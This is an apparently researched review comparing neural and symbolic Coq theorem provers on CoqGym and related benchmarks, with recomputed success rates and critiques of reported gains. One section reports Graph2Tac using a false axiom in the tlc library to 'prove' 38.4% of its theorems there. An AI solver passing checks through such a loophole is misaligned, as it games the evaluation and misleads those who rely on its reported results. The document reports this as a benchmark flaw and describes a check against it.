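4. The program then practises. It starts one step before the end of a human proof, then two steps before the end, and so on until it attempts the whole exercise. The equation above updates the values along the way. If the program finds a shorter proof than the human one, the shorter length becomes the new target. If all the predictor's suggestions fail in some state, the target there is 0.

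The filtering saved training time, but the model was trained only on short proofs, so its estimates for goals that need ten or twenty more tactics are probably much less reliable.

### Deciding which partial proof to continue

QEDCartographer's search, called A*, keeps a list of partial proofs and always continues the one with the lowest expected total length:

```
f = steps taken + sum of log_γ V(s) over all open goals s
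```

The logarithm turns each value back into a number of steps. These are the totals in the example, with the remaining steps worked out by subtraction:

| Partial proof | Steps taken | Estimated steps left | f |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| `intros` | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| `induction n` | 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| `intros`, `unfold +` | 2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| `intros`, `symmetry` | 2 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| `intros`, `destruct n` | 2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
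| `induction n`, `reflexivity` | 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| `induction n`, `reflexivity`, `simpl` | 3 | 2.9 | 5.9 |

The program starts with `intros`, as Proverbot9001 does. All three continuations have totals above 6.0, so it switches to `induction n`, by a margin of only 0.1. `reflexivity` then closes the base case, and `simpl` and `congruence` finish the proof.

### 2,445 theorems against 2,259

The developers ran this search and Proverbot9001's search with the same predictor on CoqGym, excluding coq-library-undecidability. The best-first search in the third row ranks partial proofs only by the estimated number of steps left and ignores the steps taken. Its count comes from the reported difference of 148 theorems.

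| Search | Limit per theorem | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---:|
| Depth-first | 512 steps | 2,259 |
| Depth-first | no step limit | 2,400 |
| Best-first | 512 steps | 2,297 |
| A* | 512 steps | 2,445 |

With equal budgets, A* proves 186 more theorems than depth-first search, a gain of 8.2%. *QEDCartographer* gives the gain as 11% in one place and as 226 theorems, or 9%, in another, but neither figure matches these counts. If the depth-first search has no step limit, A*'s gain falls to 45 theorems, or 1.9%.

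The paper's abstract reports that QEDCartographer proves 21.4% of theorems and Proverbot9001 proves 19.8%. Those figures fit 2,445 and 2,259 proofs out of about 11,400 theorems, so the 19.8% appears to be for Proverbot9001 with the step limit. Without the limit, Proverbot9001 would prove 21.0%. The abstract also gives 10.9% for ASTactic, but out of the larger total of 12,161, where unparsed theorems count as failures. Out of that total, QEDCartographer would prove 20.1% and the step-limited Proverbot9001 18.6%.

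With equal budgets, A* proves 271 theorems that depth-first search misses and misses 87 that depth-first search proves, for a combined total of 2,532. The paper reports a larger combined total of 2,603, which must include the depth-first search without a step limit. Even without that limit, depth-first search misses 203 of the theorems that A* proves, so A* does more than find the same proofs sooner. Those 203 proofs may be deeper than the depth limit allows depth-first search to go. The claim that the two tools together prove 15% more theorems than Proverbot9001 alone compares 2,603 with 2,259. With equal budgets throughout, the increase is 12%.

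The two searches had 2,174 proved theorems in common. On these, A* needed 33.7 search steps on average, compared with 45.9 for depth-first search, and its proofs averaged 5.9 tactics instead of 7.9. Its proof was shorter for 68% of the theorems and longer for only 2%. The paper describes the 27% reduction in steps as proofs found "27% faster", but it doesn't report times in seconds, and it notes that an A* step can be slightly slower because the program backtracks more.

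### Is it the estimate or the search order?

Best-first search with the learned estimates proves only 38 more theorems than depth-first search. Most of the improvement comes from also counting the steps already taken. The developers suggest that this helps because short proofs are more likely to work than long ones that move away from the original goal.

The estimates do matter, though. On CompCert, best-first search proved 22% more theorems with the estimates than when it ranked partial proofs by the product of the predictor's probabilities. The developers also tested the estimates without backtracking, on 3,743 CompCert subgoals. A program that always took the tactic with the best estimate proved 97.6% of them, and one that always took the predictor's first choice proved 92.8%. The developers had excluded another 2,115 subgoals that could not have been proved with this predictor even if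 the estimates were perfect, so the predictor still limits what a better search can prove.

*Rango*, which uses a language model to write tactics, shows that best-first search isn't always an improvement. Its normal search, called rollout, writes a proof one tactic at a time and starts from scratch if it fails. With the same model, *Rango* reports that rollout proved 150 of 500 theorems and best-first search proved 142 or 125, depending on how the program sampled tactics. Both best-first versions ranked partial proofs by the model's scores rather than by an estimate of the work left.

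QEDCartographer's estimates don't use the predictor's probabilities, and its developers suggest combining the two. *LeanProgress* (2025) does this for Lean by adding the predicted number of remaining steps, with a weight of 0.2, to a score based on the tactics' probabilities. It reports better results than with the probabilities alone.

### Reordering the same 20 tactics

Pattern-guided tactic search is a much simpler change. Zhang and colleagues noticed that tactics that advance a proof are more likely to follow common human patterns than tactics that fail. They collected pairs of consecutive tactics from the 57,719 human proofs in the training data, ignoring arguments and splitting compound tactics where necessary, and kept the pairs with a frequency above 1%.

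The model still suggests 20 tactics for each state. The search moves a suggestion to the front if it forms one of the common pairs with the previous tactic. It sorts these suggestions by how common their pairs are and leaves the rest in the model's order. Suppose the last tactic was `induction n` and the model suggests `apply H`, `auto`, `simpl` and `reflexivity`, in that order. If `simpl` is the most common of these after `induction`, `auto` is the second most common, and the other two are rare there, the search tries `simpl`, `auto`, `apply H` and `reflexivity`. The first tactic in a proof has no previous tactic, so its suggestions stay in the model's order.

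The search is still depth-first, with limits of 300 tactics and 600 seconds. The results are for all 13,137 test theorems, with the last column worked out from the others:

| Model | Original order | New order | Net gain | Newly proved | Lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ASTactic | 1,595 | 1,685 | 90 (5.6%) | 240 (15.0%) | 150 |
| Tac | 1,343 | 1,506 | 163 (12.1%) | 327 (24.3%) | 164 |
| Tok | 1,407 | 1,537 | 130 (9.2%) | 329 (23.4%) | 199 |
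| Passport | 1,430 | 1,504 | 74 (5.2%) | 246 (17.2%) | 172 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the newly proved theorems, which average 20% of the original totals. The reordered ASTactic proves 240 theorems that the original misses, but its net gain is only 90, so it must fail on 150 that the original proves. A common pair goes ahead of every other suggestion, even one that the model scores much higher. The method also ignores arguments. If the model suggests `apply` with five different names, all five may move to the front although only one works. Zhang and colleagues found that the new search tries slightly more tactics per step for this reason.

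The net gains are still too large to be luck. If each of ASTactic's 390 changed results had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, gains and losses would usually have differed by around 20 theorems, not the actual 90. Neighbouring theorems often succeed or fail together, which makes larger differences more likely, but all four models improved.

Running ASTactic in both orders requires time for two searches but no further training, and would prove 1,595 + 240 = 1,835 theorems, 15% more than with the original order alone.

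ASTactic doesn't read the previous tactic, so the pairs give it new information. Tac and Tok already read the previous tactics, yet they gain more. Perhaps they never learned to use the proof history well, or a weaker ranking is easier to improve. Even with the new order, Tac, Tok and Passport all prove fewer theorems than the original ASTactic.

Average proof length also fell for three of the models. Passport's fell from 7.65 tactics to 6.20, while ASTactic's rose slightly. The averages before and after the change cover different theorems, so they are weaker evidence than QEDCartographer's comparison on shared theorems.

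### Better search or richer inputs?

Researchers have claimed larger gains from richer inputs, up to 45% in the abstract of *Passport*, but some of those gains involved extra searches as well as richer inputs. The next table includes only comparisons with equal numbers of searches.

| Change | Compared with | Extra theorems | Gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Names added to ASTactic | Retrained, weaker ASTactic | 304 | 29% |
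| Names added to ASTactic | Original ASTactic | 48 | 4% |
| Names added to Tok | Tok in the 2026 rerun | 23 | 2% |
| Common pairs first, ASTactic | Same model, original order | 90 | 6% |
| Common pairs first, Tok | Same model, original order | 130 | 9% |
| A* with learned estimates | Same predictor, depth-first | 186 | 8% |

The test sets differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The 29% figure depends on the weaker, retrained baseline. The search gains don't depend on that baseline, because each comparison uses the same predictor with both searches, but they do depend on the search budget, as the 45-theorem lead over the unlimited depth-first search shows.

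A new search method can still depend on training data. QEDCartographer's estimates come from a second trained model, and the tactic pairs come from human proofs. In both cases, the search uses information about proofs that the predictor either lacks or uses poorly.

Tok and Passport allow the most direct comparison, because Zhang and colleagues ran both on the same theorems with the same limits. Adding names to Tok gains 23 proofs, while reordering its suggestions gains 130. With both models' suggestions reordered, Tok proves 1,537 theorems and Passport 1,504, so the small advantage from names becomes a deficit of 33.

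## How do the predictors compare with CoqHammer and with copying nearby proofs?

ASTactic proves about one CoqGym test theorem in eight. Two methods that use no neural network can do much better. CoqHammer sends the theorem to external automatic provers, and Tactician, a Coq plug-in, reuses tactics that people have recently written in similar situations.

### How CoqHammer finds a proof

Czajka and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Hammer for Coq*, describe a tool that works in three stages:

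1. It selects premises. Simple statistical methods learn from earlier proofs which lemmas tend to go with which statements, and pick between 32 and 1,024 lemmas that look useful for the goal.
2. It translates the goal and these lemmas into first-order logic, in which "for all" can range over objects such as numbers but not over properties of numbers. It then runs provers such as Vampire, E and Z3 on the result.
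3. It rebuilds the proof. CoqHammer notes which lemmas the external prover used, and its own tactics search for a Coq proof from those lemmas.

In one example, the goal is to prove that if an element occurs in certain short lists, it also occurs in a longer list built from them. The external prover E found a proof almost at once from six lemmas in the standard library, and CoqHammer rebuilt it in Coq. In tests on the standard library, CoqHammer rebuilt 4,215 of 4,841 external proofs. An external proof may be wrong because the translation can lose information that matters, but the method is safe because Coq's kernel checks the rebuilt proof.

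Induction doesn't fit into this scheme. It is the principle that, for any property P, if P holds for 0 and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then P holds for every number. A first-order formula can't express "for any property". According to its documentation, CoqHammer never performs induction, so users must do it themselves first. Czajka and Kaliszyk give an example about joining lists that CoqHammer can't prove on its own. After a person types `induction l`, it proves both remaining cases.

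CoqHammer can still prove many theorems about numbers and lists, because it can cite any lemma already available, including those proved by induction. It works best on goals close to first-order logic and is weaker on goals that rely on Coq's more elaborate types. Rocq's *package coq-hammer* (2025) lists a November 2025 release for version 9.1, so the tool is still maintained.

### CoqHammer on CoqGym

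Yang and Deng ran four external provers at the same time and counted a success if any of them led to a proof. CoqHammer proved 17.8% of the theorems with 20 seconds and 24.8% with ten minutes. This comparison is unusually clean because the tool, the theorems and the computers stayed the same. The extra time alone brought 39% more proofs, a larger gain than the 29% that *Passport* reported from adding names to its retrained copy of ASTactic.

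First and Brun report that CoqHammer proved 26.6% of the theorems, or 2,865 of 10,782, with coq-library-undecidability excluded. If this result comes from the same ten-minute runs, CoqHammer proved about 390 of the 2,355 theorems in the excluded project, or 17%. Excluding the project would then alone have raised CoqHammer's score by almost two percentage points.

CoqHammer therefore proves over twice as many theorems as ASTactic. It also proves 527 more than Diva, which runs 62 searches per theorem. But the predictors can use induction, so they prove many theorems that CoqHammer misses:

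| Added to CoqHammer | Test theorems | CoqHammer alone | Together | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ASTactic, run separately | 10,782 | 2,865 (26.6%) | 3,167 (29.4%) | 302 |
| Diva, run separately | 10,782 | 2,865 (26.6%) | 3,646 (33.8%) | 781 |
| ASTactic, in the same search | 13,137 | about 3,260 (24.8%) | about 3,940 (30.0%) | about 680 |

The first row follows from First and Brun's counts of which tools proved which theorems. The last row comes from Yang and Deng's experiment, in which the program calls CoqHammer on each goal and uses a tactic from ASTactic only if CoqHammer fails. ASTactic can then supply the `induction` tactic, as the person did in the list example, and CoqHammer can prove the resulting cases. The combined program typically needed fewer than ten tactics per proof.

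Combining the two tools in one search seems to work better than running them separately. The larger test set accounts for only part of the difference between 302 and 680 extra theorems. ASTactic alone proved only about 280 theorems in the additional project, so even if CoqHammer had missed all of them, separate runs would have gained at most about 582. At least 100 or so theorems must therefore have needed both tools in one proof.

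### Looking up a similar proof state

Tactician's method is much simpler than a neural network. As Coq runs human proofs, Tactician stores each proof state with the tactic the person used there. For a new proof state, it finds the most similar stored states, called nearest neighbours, and suggests their tactics. A search then tries these suggestions in Coq.

Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers (2020), in *Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant*, describe a state by its features, which are the names it contains and the pairs of neighbouring names. The features of (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) include `plus`, `x` and `plus_x`. One of their measures of similarity between two sets of features A and B is

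```
similarity(A, B) = (total weight of features in both A and B)
                   / (total weight of features in A or B)

weight(x) = log(N / N_x)
```

N is the number of stored states, and N_x is the number that contain feature x. A name found in nine out of ten states has a weight of about 0.1, while a name found in one out of a thousand has a weight of about 6.9. Two states that share a rare name therefore get a much higher similarity score than two that share only an equals sign.

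The measure is crude, since the goals n + 0 = n and 0 + n = n have nearly the same features although the first needs induction and the second follows by computation. The solver also copies tactics exactly, so it can't replace one lemma name with another. But it needs no training and can copy tactics that ASTactic's grammar leaves out, including ones defined within the project. For instance, many proofs in one file of a homotopy type theory library consist of the custom tactic `make_equiv`. According to *Graph2Tac*, the nearest-neighbour solver proved a theorem there that none of the other solvers could.

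Tactician can also find less obvious proofs. *The Tactician (extended version)* (2020) gives the example of a function f that reverses order, so larger inputs give smaller outputs. The theorem says that the maximum of f(x) and f(y) is f applied to the minimum of x and y. Tactician proved it, and one of the lemmas it picked out as similar makes the corresponding statement about minimums for a function that preserves order.

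On the standard library, Blaauwbroek and colleagues' best version proved 34.0% of the lemmas, with 40 seconds for each. When they compared every stored state with the new one, they proved 32.0% by keeping only the latest 1,000 steps and 29.9% by keeping them all. Searching a small store is faster, and recent tactics are often useful again.

### Six CoqGym projects

*Graph2Tac* later ran a version of this solver, limited to the latest 1,000 steps, on six of CoqGym's test projects (buchberger, coquelicot, hoare-tut, huffman, zorns-lemma and PolTac) and compared its results with published ones. The last column covers all six projects.

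| Method | coquelicot | huffman | PolTac | All six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbour | 23.4% | 16.9% | 73.5% | 28.4% |
| CoqHammer | 18.6% | 23.6% | 79.6% | 27.2% |
| Proverbot9001 | 10.7% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 19.4% |
| Diva | 12.8% | 17.8% | 46.8% | 19.3% |
| TacTok with Passport | 8.2% | 9.6% | 37.2% | 12.9% |
| ASTactic | 6.5% | 8.0% | 32.5% | 10.5% |

Copying nearby tactics proves nearly three times the share of theorems that ASTactic does. But on huffman, which verifies a data compression method, CoqHammer, Proverbot9001 and Diva all prove a larger share than copying does.

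*Graph2Tac* calls the comparison informal and inconclusive, for these reasons:

- **Theorems.** The methods ran on different versions of Coq and of the projects. The total is 3,036 theorems for CoqHammer and the ASTactic family, 3,299 for Proverbot9001 and 3,400 for nearest neighbour. Zorns-lemma alone grew from 149 theorems to 259.
- **Time.** Nearest neighbour, CoqHammer and ASTactic had ten minutes per theorem. TacTok had two searches of ten minutes and Diva more than 60, while Proverbot9001 had a depth limit but no time limit.
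- **Hardware.** ASTactic ran on two processor cores and nearest neighbour on one.
- **Training data.** Proverbot9001 trained on only approximately the same projects as the ASTactic family, and nearest neighbour did not train at all.
- **CoqHammer.** The published results probably come from a different version of CoqHammer, with different external provers, from the one that *Graph2Tac* tested.

The choice of projects also depended on availability. Only seven of CoqGym's test projects were in *Graph2Tac*'s data, and goedel had changed too much to use.

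Most of these differences can't account for a gap as large as the one between 28.4% and 10.5%. The changed project sizes, for example, slightly lower nearest neighbour's total, which would be 29.7% if it kept its rate on each project but the projects had their CoqGym sizes. The lead over CoqHammer, however, is only 1.2 percentage points, and the caveats could easily explain it.

*Rango* reports a second comparison, on its own data set, in which Rango proves 29% more theorems than Tactician and 66% more than Proverbot9001. If both figures cover the same theorems, Tactician proves about 29% more than Proverbot9001, a clear lead but smaller than the one in the table.

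### What an online solver has to work with

The solver in the table is online, which means it can use material from the project it is being tested on. When it attempts the fiftieth theorem in a file, it can look up the human proofs of the first 49, including those of theorems it failed to prove, because the test program restores each human proof before moving on. An offline solver can use only material from its training projects.

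Giving the solver the proofs of neighbouring theorems during the test defeats much of the purpose of CoqGym's split by project. ASTactic's input can include a few earlier statements from the project, but not their proofs.

*Graph2Tac* measured how much this matters on 2,000 theorems chosen at random from a different set of test projects. Each solver had ten minutes on one processor core, apart from a version of the transformer that also had a graphics card. The transformer is a small language model that writes tactics as text. These are the rates after *Graph2Tac* left out two projects:

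| Solver | New material it can use | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Transformer, no graphics card | none beyond the proof state | 10.5% |
| Transformer, with graphics card | none beyond the proof state | 14.8% |
| Nearest neighbour, offline | none beyond the proof state | 15.0% |
| CoqHammer | earlier lemmas | 17.4% |
| Graph2Tac without its definition model | none beyond the proof state | 17.5% |
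| Nearest neighbour, online | earlier proofs | 25.8% |
| Graph2Tac | earlier definitions and lemmas | 26.1% |

The online version of the nearest-neighbour solver proves 72% more theorems than the offline version, but the two also search differently. The online version compares the new state with the latest 1,000 steps, while the offline version uses a faster, approximate search through all its training proofs. *Graph2Tac* tested six versions to separate these effects. Access to earlier proofs in the same file helped a lot, while access to other new files and the 1,000-step limit helped less. Much of the solver's strength therefore comes from copying tactics within a file, so it is less useful at the start of one.

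Graph2Tac, the neural network that gives the paper its name, uses new material differently. It represents each definition as a graph of the parts it is built from. In training, it learns a vector for every definition it meets. A second network learns to work out the same vector from the graph alone, with the loss

```
loss = 1 − (computed vector · learned vector)
```

Both vectors have length 1, so the loss is 0 when they are equal. For a new project, the network computes a vector for each new definition, starting with those that the others depend on. Graph2Tac can then recognise the definition in a goal and choose new lemmas as arguments without using the new proofs. Passport uses only the definition's name.

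Whether the comparison with ASTactic is fair depends on its purpose. Someone halfway through a Coq project has dozens of finished proofs, and a tool that ignores them wastes useful information, so the online result is the relevant one for that person. But the online result is unfair to the offline predictors as a test of what a model has learned about proofs in general. The offline nearest-neighbour solver is a better comparison for that purpose, and at 15.0% it is about level with the transformer. *Graph2Tac* did not run ASTactic or its successors on these theorems.

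*Graph2Tac* also argues that its solvers must beat the older predictors because they beat CoqHammer, which beats those predictors. This is plausible but not certain, since rankings can change with the theorems tested. CoqHammer is far behind the online nearest-neighbour solver here but almost level with it on the six CoqGym projects. *Graph2Tac* suggests that CoqHammer's translation suits the standard library better than these projects, and adds that running it on one core with default settings may understate its performance.

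A trained model can use nearby proofs too. *Rango*'s language model reads similar proofs from the current project before it writes each tactic, and proves 47% more theorems with them than without.

### Sharing one time limit

Nearest neighbour and Graph2Tac use different information, so they should work well together. *Graph2Tac* tested this without giving the pair any extra time. When n solvers share a time limit t, each gets t/n, and a theorem counts only if at least one solver proves it in that time. Suppose one solver takes four minutes to prove one theorem, and another takes seven minutes to prove a different one. An ordinary union that gives each solver ten minutes counts both theorems. If the solvers share the ten minutes, each gets five, so only the first theorem counts.

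Scored this way, the pair proves 33.2% of the theorems, 27% more than Graph2Tac alone. Both get ten minutes in total, so the gain doesn't come from extra time. *Graph2Tac* scores CoqHammer by the same rule, dividing the time among four external provers and one of CoqHammer's own tactics.

Diva would lose few proofs under the rule. Ten minutes split among its 62 models gives each one 9.7 seconds, about as much as each gets in ten minutes of one-second turns. As calculated earlier, Diva finds at least 2,270 of its 2,338 proofs within ten minutes when the models take turns.

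A time limit also rewards speed, and some of these solvers are ten times as fast as others. The transformer proves 41% more theorems with a graphics card than without one, although its suggestions are no better. To separate speed from quality, *Graph2Tac* also plots the share of theorems proved against the number of model calls, which are the search's requests for suggestions. Graph2Tac without its definition model proves more theorems than the transformer in the same time, but about as many with the same number of calls. Calls are an imperfect measure too, because one call can return many more suggestions than another, up to 256 in Graph2Tac's case.

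### A proof of anything

One of the two projects that *Graph2Tac* left out was hott, which replaces the standard library that CoqHammer needs. The other was tlc, a general-purpose library that contains this line:

```
Axiom skip_axiom : False.
```

Coq accepts an axiom without proof, and every statement follows from `False`. An axiom that states `False` therefore lets developers postpone a proof, but it also lets a solver "prove" any theorem. Graph2Tac used such an axiom for 192 (38.4%) of the 500 tlc theorems in a five-minute test. A version that also read the names of definitions used it only five times, which is the main reason it scored much lower on tlc than the version without names.

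The kernel worked correctly, because it checks that a proof follows from the axioms, not that the axioms make sense. Tlc is not among CoqGym's test projects, but any project with a false axiom or a false lemma admitted without proof would have the same loophole. Coq's `Print Assumptions` command lists the axioms a proof depends on, so a scoring program can check that list before counting the proof as a success.

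## Which theorems do these provers solve, and where do they fail?

The proofs that ASTactic finds average 6.0 steps, while the human proofs in the test set average 12.5. Yang and Deng take this to mean that theorems with longer proofs are much harder for the model. But the first average covers only the roughly 1,600 theorems that ASTactic proves, while the second covers all 13,137. ASTactic may be proving theorems that have short human proofs, or finding shorter proofs than people did.

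It does sometimes find a shorter one. Yang and Deng give the example of a theorem about real numbers, (r1 − r2) · r3 = r1 · r3 − r2 · r3:

```
Human proof                               ASTactic's proof

intros.                                   intros.
unfold Rminus.                            ring.
rewrite <- Ropp_mult_distr_l_reverse.
apply Rmult_plus_distr_r.
```

The person turned the subtraction into the addition of a negative number, then used one lemma to move the minus sign and another to multiply out the sum. The decision procedure `ring` does all of this in one step. In a more extreme case from *Passport*, the tool proved a theorem with two tactics, while the human proof used 139.

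Such shortcuts are not typical. Zhang and colleagues found that generated proofs are longer on average than human proofs of the same theorems. The human proofs of the theorems that ASTactic proves therefore probably average under six steps, less than half the average for the test set. The tool in *Passport* also proved mostly theorems with short human proofs. Of the roughly 1,280 theorems it proved, about 350 have human proofs of at least five tactics, and only 65 have human proofs of at least ten.

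The average of 12.5 is itself a poor guide to the typical theorem, because a few very long proofs can raise it a great deal. Nine proofs of 4 steps and one of 89 also average 12.5. It is more useful to know how often a prover succeeds on short and on long proofs. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues report this for Proverbot9001 on CompCert, and the second row below follows by subtraction:

| Length of human proof | Theorems | Proved | Success rate |
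|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 commands or fewer | 256 | 89 | 35% |
| More than 10 commands | 245 | 8 | 3% |
| All | 501 | 97 | 19% |

The overall rate of 19% describes neither half of the test set well. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also separate the failures in which the search ran out of things to try from those in which it reached the depth limit. A deeper search could help only with the latter.

### Theorems that CoqHammer can't prove

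In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for possible reasons for failure other than length. They used the results of ASTactic, Tac, Tok, Passport, Proverbot9001 and PALM on the 8,879 theorems that all six had attempted. They examined the theorem statements and the human proofs, and they also examined the searches of the four tools that had detailed records.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the theorems into first-order ones and higher-order ones, which can also make claims about all functions or all properties. They counted a theorem as first-order if CoqHammer proved it and higher-order if CoqHammer failed. By this test, higher-order theorems make up 15.3% of the theorems Tok proves, the lowest share among the six provers, and 38.6% of those PALM proves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current tools mostly handle first-order theorems and struggle with higher-order ones.

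This test measures whether CoqHammer can prove a statement, not whether the statement is first-order. The associativity of addition is first-order because it is only about numbers. CoqHammer can prove it by citing the standard library's version, but without that lemma the proof would need induction, which CoqHammer never performs. The test could therefore label the same statement "first-order" in one file and "higher-order" in another. Conversely, "if x = y, then f(x) = f(y) for every function f" is higher-order, but CoqHammer should prove it easily. Czajka and Kaliszyk designed its translation to cover Coq's logic in general, so a function can become an ordinary object in the translated problem.

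CoqHammer can also fail because of how a statement is written. Its documentation lists a weakness with boolean reflection, a style that expresses statements as computations returning true or false. The longer time limit would also move about 920 theorems from "higher-order" to "first-order", because CoqHammer proved them only with that limit. Zhang and colleagues don't report the time limit they used.

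PALM's high share is especially hard to interpret because PALM calls CoqHammer while it repairs proofs written by a language model. If the language model supplies `induction` and CoqHammer proves the remaining cases, the theorem counts as higher-order even though CoqHammer found most of the proof.

The shares also don't show how often a tool succeeds on each kind of theorem, which depends on how many of each kind there are. For three of the older provers, the overlap with CoqHammer on 26 projects gives these rates:

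| Prover | Of the 2,865 that CoqHammer proves | Of the 7,917 that it misses | Share of proofs that CoqHammer misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASTactic | 1,020 (36%) | 302 (4%) | 23% |
| TacTok | 1,059 (37%) | 329 (4%) | 24% |
| Diva | 1,557 (54%) | 781 (10%) | 33% |

ASTactic is about nine times as likely to prove a theorem that CoqHammer can prove as one that it can't. So the predictors and CoqHammer succeed on many of the same theorems, even though they work very differently. The most likely explanation is that many of these theorems are easy for almost any method.

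The last column rises as a prover improves, but this doesn't mean that the better prover is good at higher-order logic. Diva's models use the same grammar as ASTactic, and none of them alone proves more theorems than ASTactic. Even so, CoqHammer fails to prove 479 (47%) of the 1,016 theorems that Diva adds to ASTactic's total. New proofs have to come from the theorems that ASTactic left unproved, and CoqHammer fails to prove 80% of those.

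The same applies to the theorems that Tok proves only when the search tries common tactic pairs first. CoqHammer fails to prove 39% of them, compared with 17% of the theorems Tok proved originally. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the new search order is better at complex theorems, but almost any method that proved more theorems would probably show a similar rise.

### Symbols and lemmas

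Zhang and colleagues also measured complexity by counting the logical and mathematical symbols in each statement, such as quantifiers, implications and inequalities. All six tools succeed less often on statements with more symbols. Theorems with "and", "or" or "not" have the lowest success rates, and those with quantifiers have the highest. The high rate for quantifiers may mean little, because most general statements in Coq start with "for all", so that group contains many of the simplest theorems.

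The general decline is believable and doesn't depend on CoqHammer, but the number of symbols depends partly on the author's style. For example, "n is even" contains none of them if the project has defined `even`, but at least a quantifier if the author writes out that n = 2 · k for some k.

The ranking of the tools by how much extra symbols lower their success rates is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues call PALM the most stable because its correlation is closest to 0, and Proverbot9001 the least stable because its correlation is closest to −1. But a correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. A tool whose success rate fell evenly from 20% to 19% would have a correlation of −1, while one whose rate fell unevenly from 40% to 5% would have a weaker correlation despite the much larger drop. The slopes of the lines would better measure how much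 each tool's success rate falls as symbols are added.

Success is also lower for all six tools when the human proof uses a previously proved lemma. Zhang and colleagues describe these theorems as requiring "auxiliary lemmas" and suggest that the tools lack the insight to formulate such lemmas, but finding an existing lemma is a different problem from inventing one.

Suppose a prover has to show that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. After `induction`, the proof needs a fact about reversing a list with one element added at the end. If the library contains this fact, the prover has to find it among thousands of others. If it doesn't, the prover has to come up with the fact and prove it, which ASTactic can't do because its grammar has no tactic for stating a new fact in the middle of a proof.

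The study counted only uses of existing lemmas, so it provides little evidence about inventing new ones. Its findings do fit with ASTactic's limit of 10 premises from the environment, since the model's tactics can't name any other library lemma. The tools also do relatively badly on theorems whose human proofs rely on rewriting, which often needs a named equation.

A theorem whose human proof cites a lemma can sometimes be proved without one. The human proof of the theorem about (r1 − r2) · r3 cites two lemmas, while ASTactic's proof cites none. Proofs that use lemmas may also be longer or harder in other ways. Comparing theorems whose human proofs are similar in length would help show how much of the drop comes from the lemmas themselves.

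### Failed searches

The search records of ASTactic, Tac, Tok and Passport show that these tools try more tactics per step near the start of a proof than deeper in, and more in failed searches than in successful ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models that are too confident in tactics that Coq rejects or that lead back to an earlier state.

Some of the difference comes from how the search works. If the right tactic is always the model's third suggestion, a successful search tries three tactics at each step, but if the right tactic is missing from the list, the search tries all 20 before it gives up on that state. A failed search therefore tends to try more tactics per step even if the model's other suggestions are just as good. The decline with depth has a similar cause, since a search in which all 20 opening tactics fail adds 20 attempts at the first step and none at later steps.

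The records support the view that many searches go wrong early, which fits the earlier examples of depth-first search getting stuck below a bad first choice. Researchers could test for overconfidence by running the model's top five suggestions at every state, including suggestions the search didn't need, and comparing how many Coq rejects in successful and failed searches.

### What a one-point gain can hide

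On the 26 projects, one percentage point is about 108 theorems, and a single project can account for much of a point. Coqrel has 2.4% of the theorems but 14% of ASTactic's proofs. Without it, ASTactic's success rate would fall from 12.3% to 10.8%. Verdi-raft, coquelicot and jordan-curve-theorem together have 39% of the theorems but only 17% of the proofs. ASTactic proves 156 more theorems than Tok, and nearly half of that lead comes from coqrel and UnifySL.

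Two provers can also make the same gain on very different theorems. In this invented example, an old prover solves 1,200 of 10,000 theorems, and two new ones each solve 1,300:

| Steps in human proof | Theorems | Old prover | New prover A | New prover B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 4 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,095 | 1,005 |
| 5 to 10 | 3,000 | 180 | 185 | 215 |
| More than 10 | 3,000 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
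| All | 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

Suppose two provers each score one percentage point higher than an older prover. Prover A proves more of the short theorems that the old prover could already often prove, perhaps because someone added one useful arithmetic tactic to its grammar. Prover B proves four times as many theorems with long human proofs as the old prover did, which would be a much more interesting result.

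Retraining a model can change which theorems it proves, even when nothing else changes. The 20 identically trained models in *Passport* together proved 1,564 theorems, 285 more than the average model proved alone. A few impressive new proofs are therefore not enough to identify a prover like B.

To tell these cases apart, a paper would have to publish:

- the theorems gained and lost in each project, not only the net change;
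- success rates by length of human proof, with compound tactics split into single ones and the number of theorems in each group;
- how many of the new proofs CoqHammer finds within a stated time limit, and how many a fixed list of common tactics finds;
- for theorems whose human proofs cite a lemma, whether the model could see that lemma;
- how many of the new theorems the old model proves when its developers retrain it several times.

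Researchers can work out most of this later if the developers release the result for every theorem, along with the generated proofs and search records. Zhang and colleagues could include PALM and Proverbot9001 in their study only because PALM's results were public and Proverbot9001's developers supplied theirs on request.

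## How do language-model provers do on CoqGym theorems?

ASTactic and its successors were trained only on CoqGym's proofs. Newer provers use general language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, which were trained on large amounts of text and code. These models write Coq as ordinary text, so they can produce compound tactics, new expressions and new lemmas, none of which ASTactic's grammar allows. They can also write a whole proof at once, but most of these proofs contain mistakes. The provers PALM, Cobblestone and QUARRY use a language model to plan a proof and CoqHammer to fill in much of the detail.

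### PALM: draft, then repair

*Proof Automation with Large Language Models* begins by classifying 520 errors in proofs that GPT-3.5 wrote for 579 theorems from verdi. In half of them, the proof applied a lemma or hypothesis that didn't match the goal. In another 15%, it named something that didn't exist, and in 12%, it tried to rewrite a term that wasn't there. The overall plan was often sensible, though. GPT-3.5 often used induction where it was appropriate but couldn't finish the resulting cases.

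PALM is designed around these findings:

1. It finds lemmas that resemble the theorem and gives them to the language model, together with two example proofs.
2. The model writes one complete proof, which PALM runs in Coq.
3. If Coq reports an error, PALM tries a fixed repair. For example, it replaces an unknown name with a similar existing one, or passes a misapplied lemma to a CoqHammer tactic that may find the right use for it.
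4. If the repair fails, PALM calls CoqHammer on the current goal. If CoqHammer fails too, PALM undoes the last tactic and tries again. When it can't prove one case of a split, it drops the whole split.

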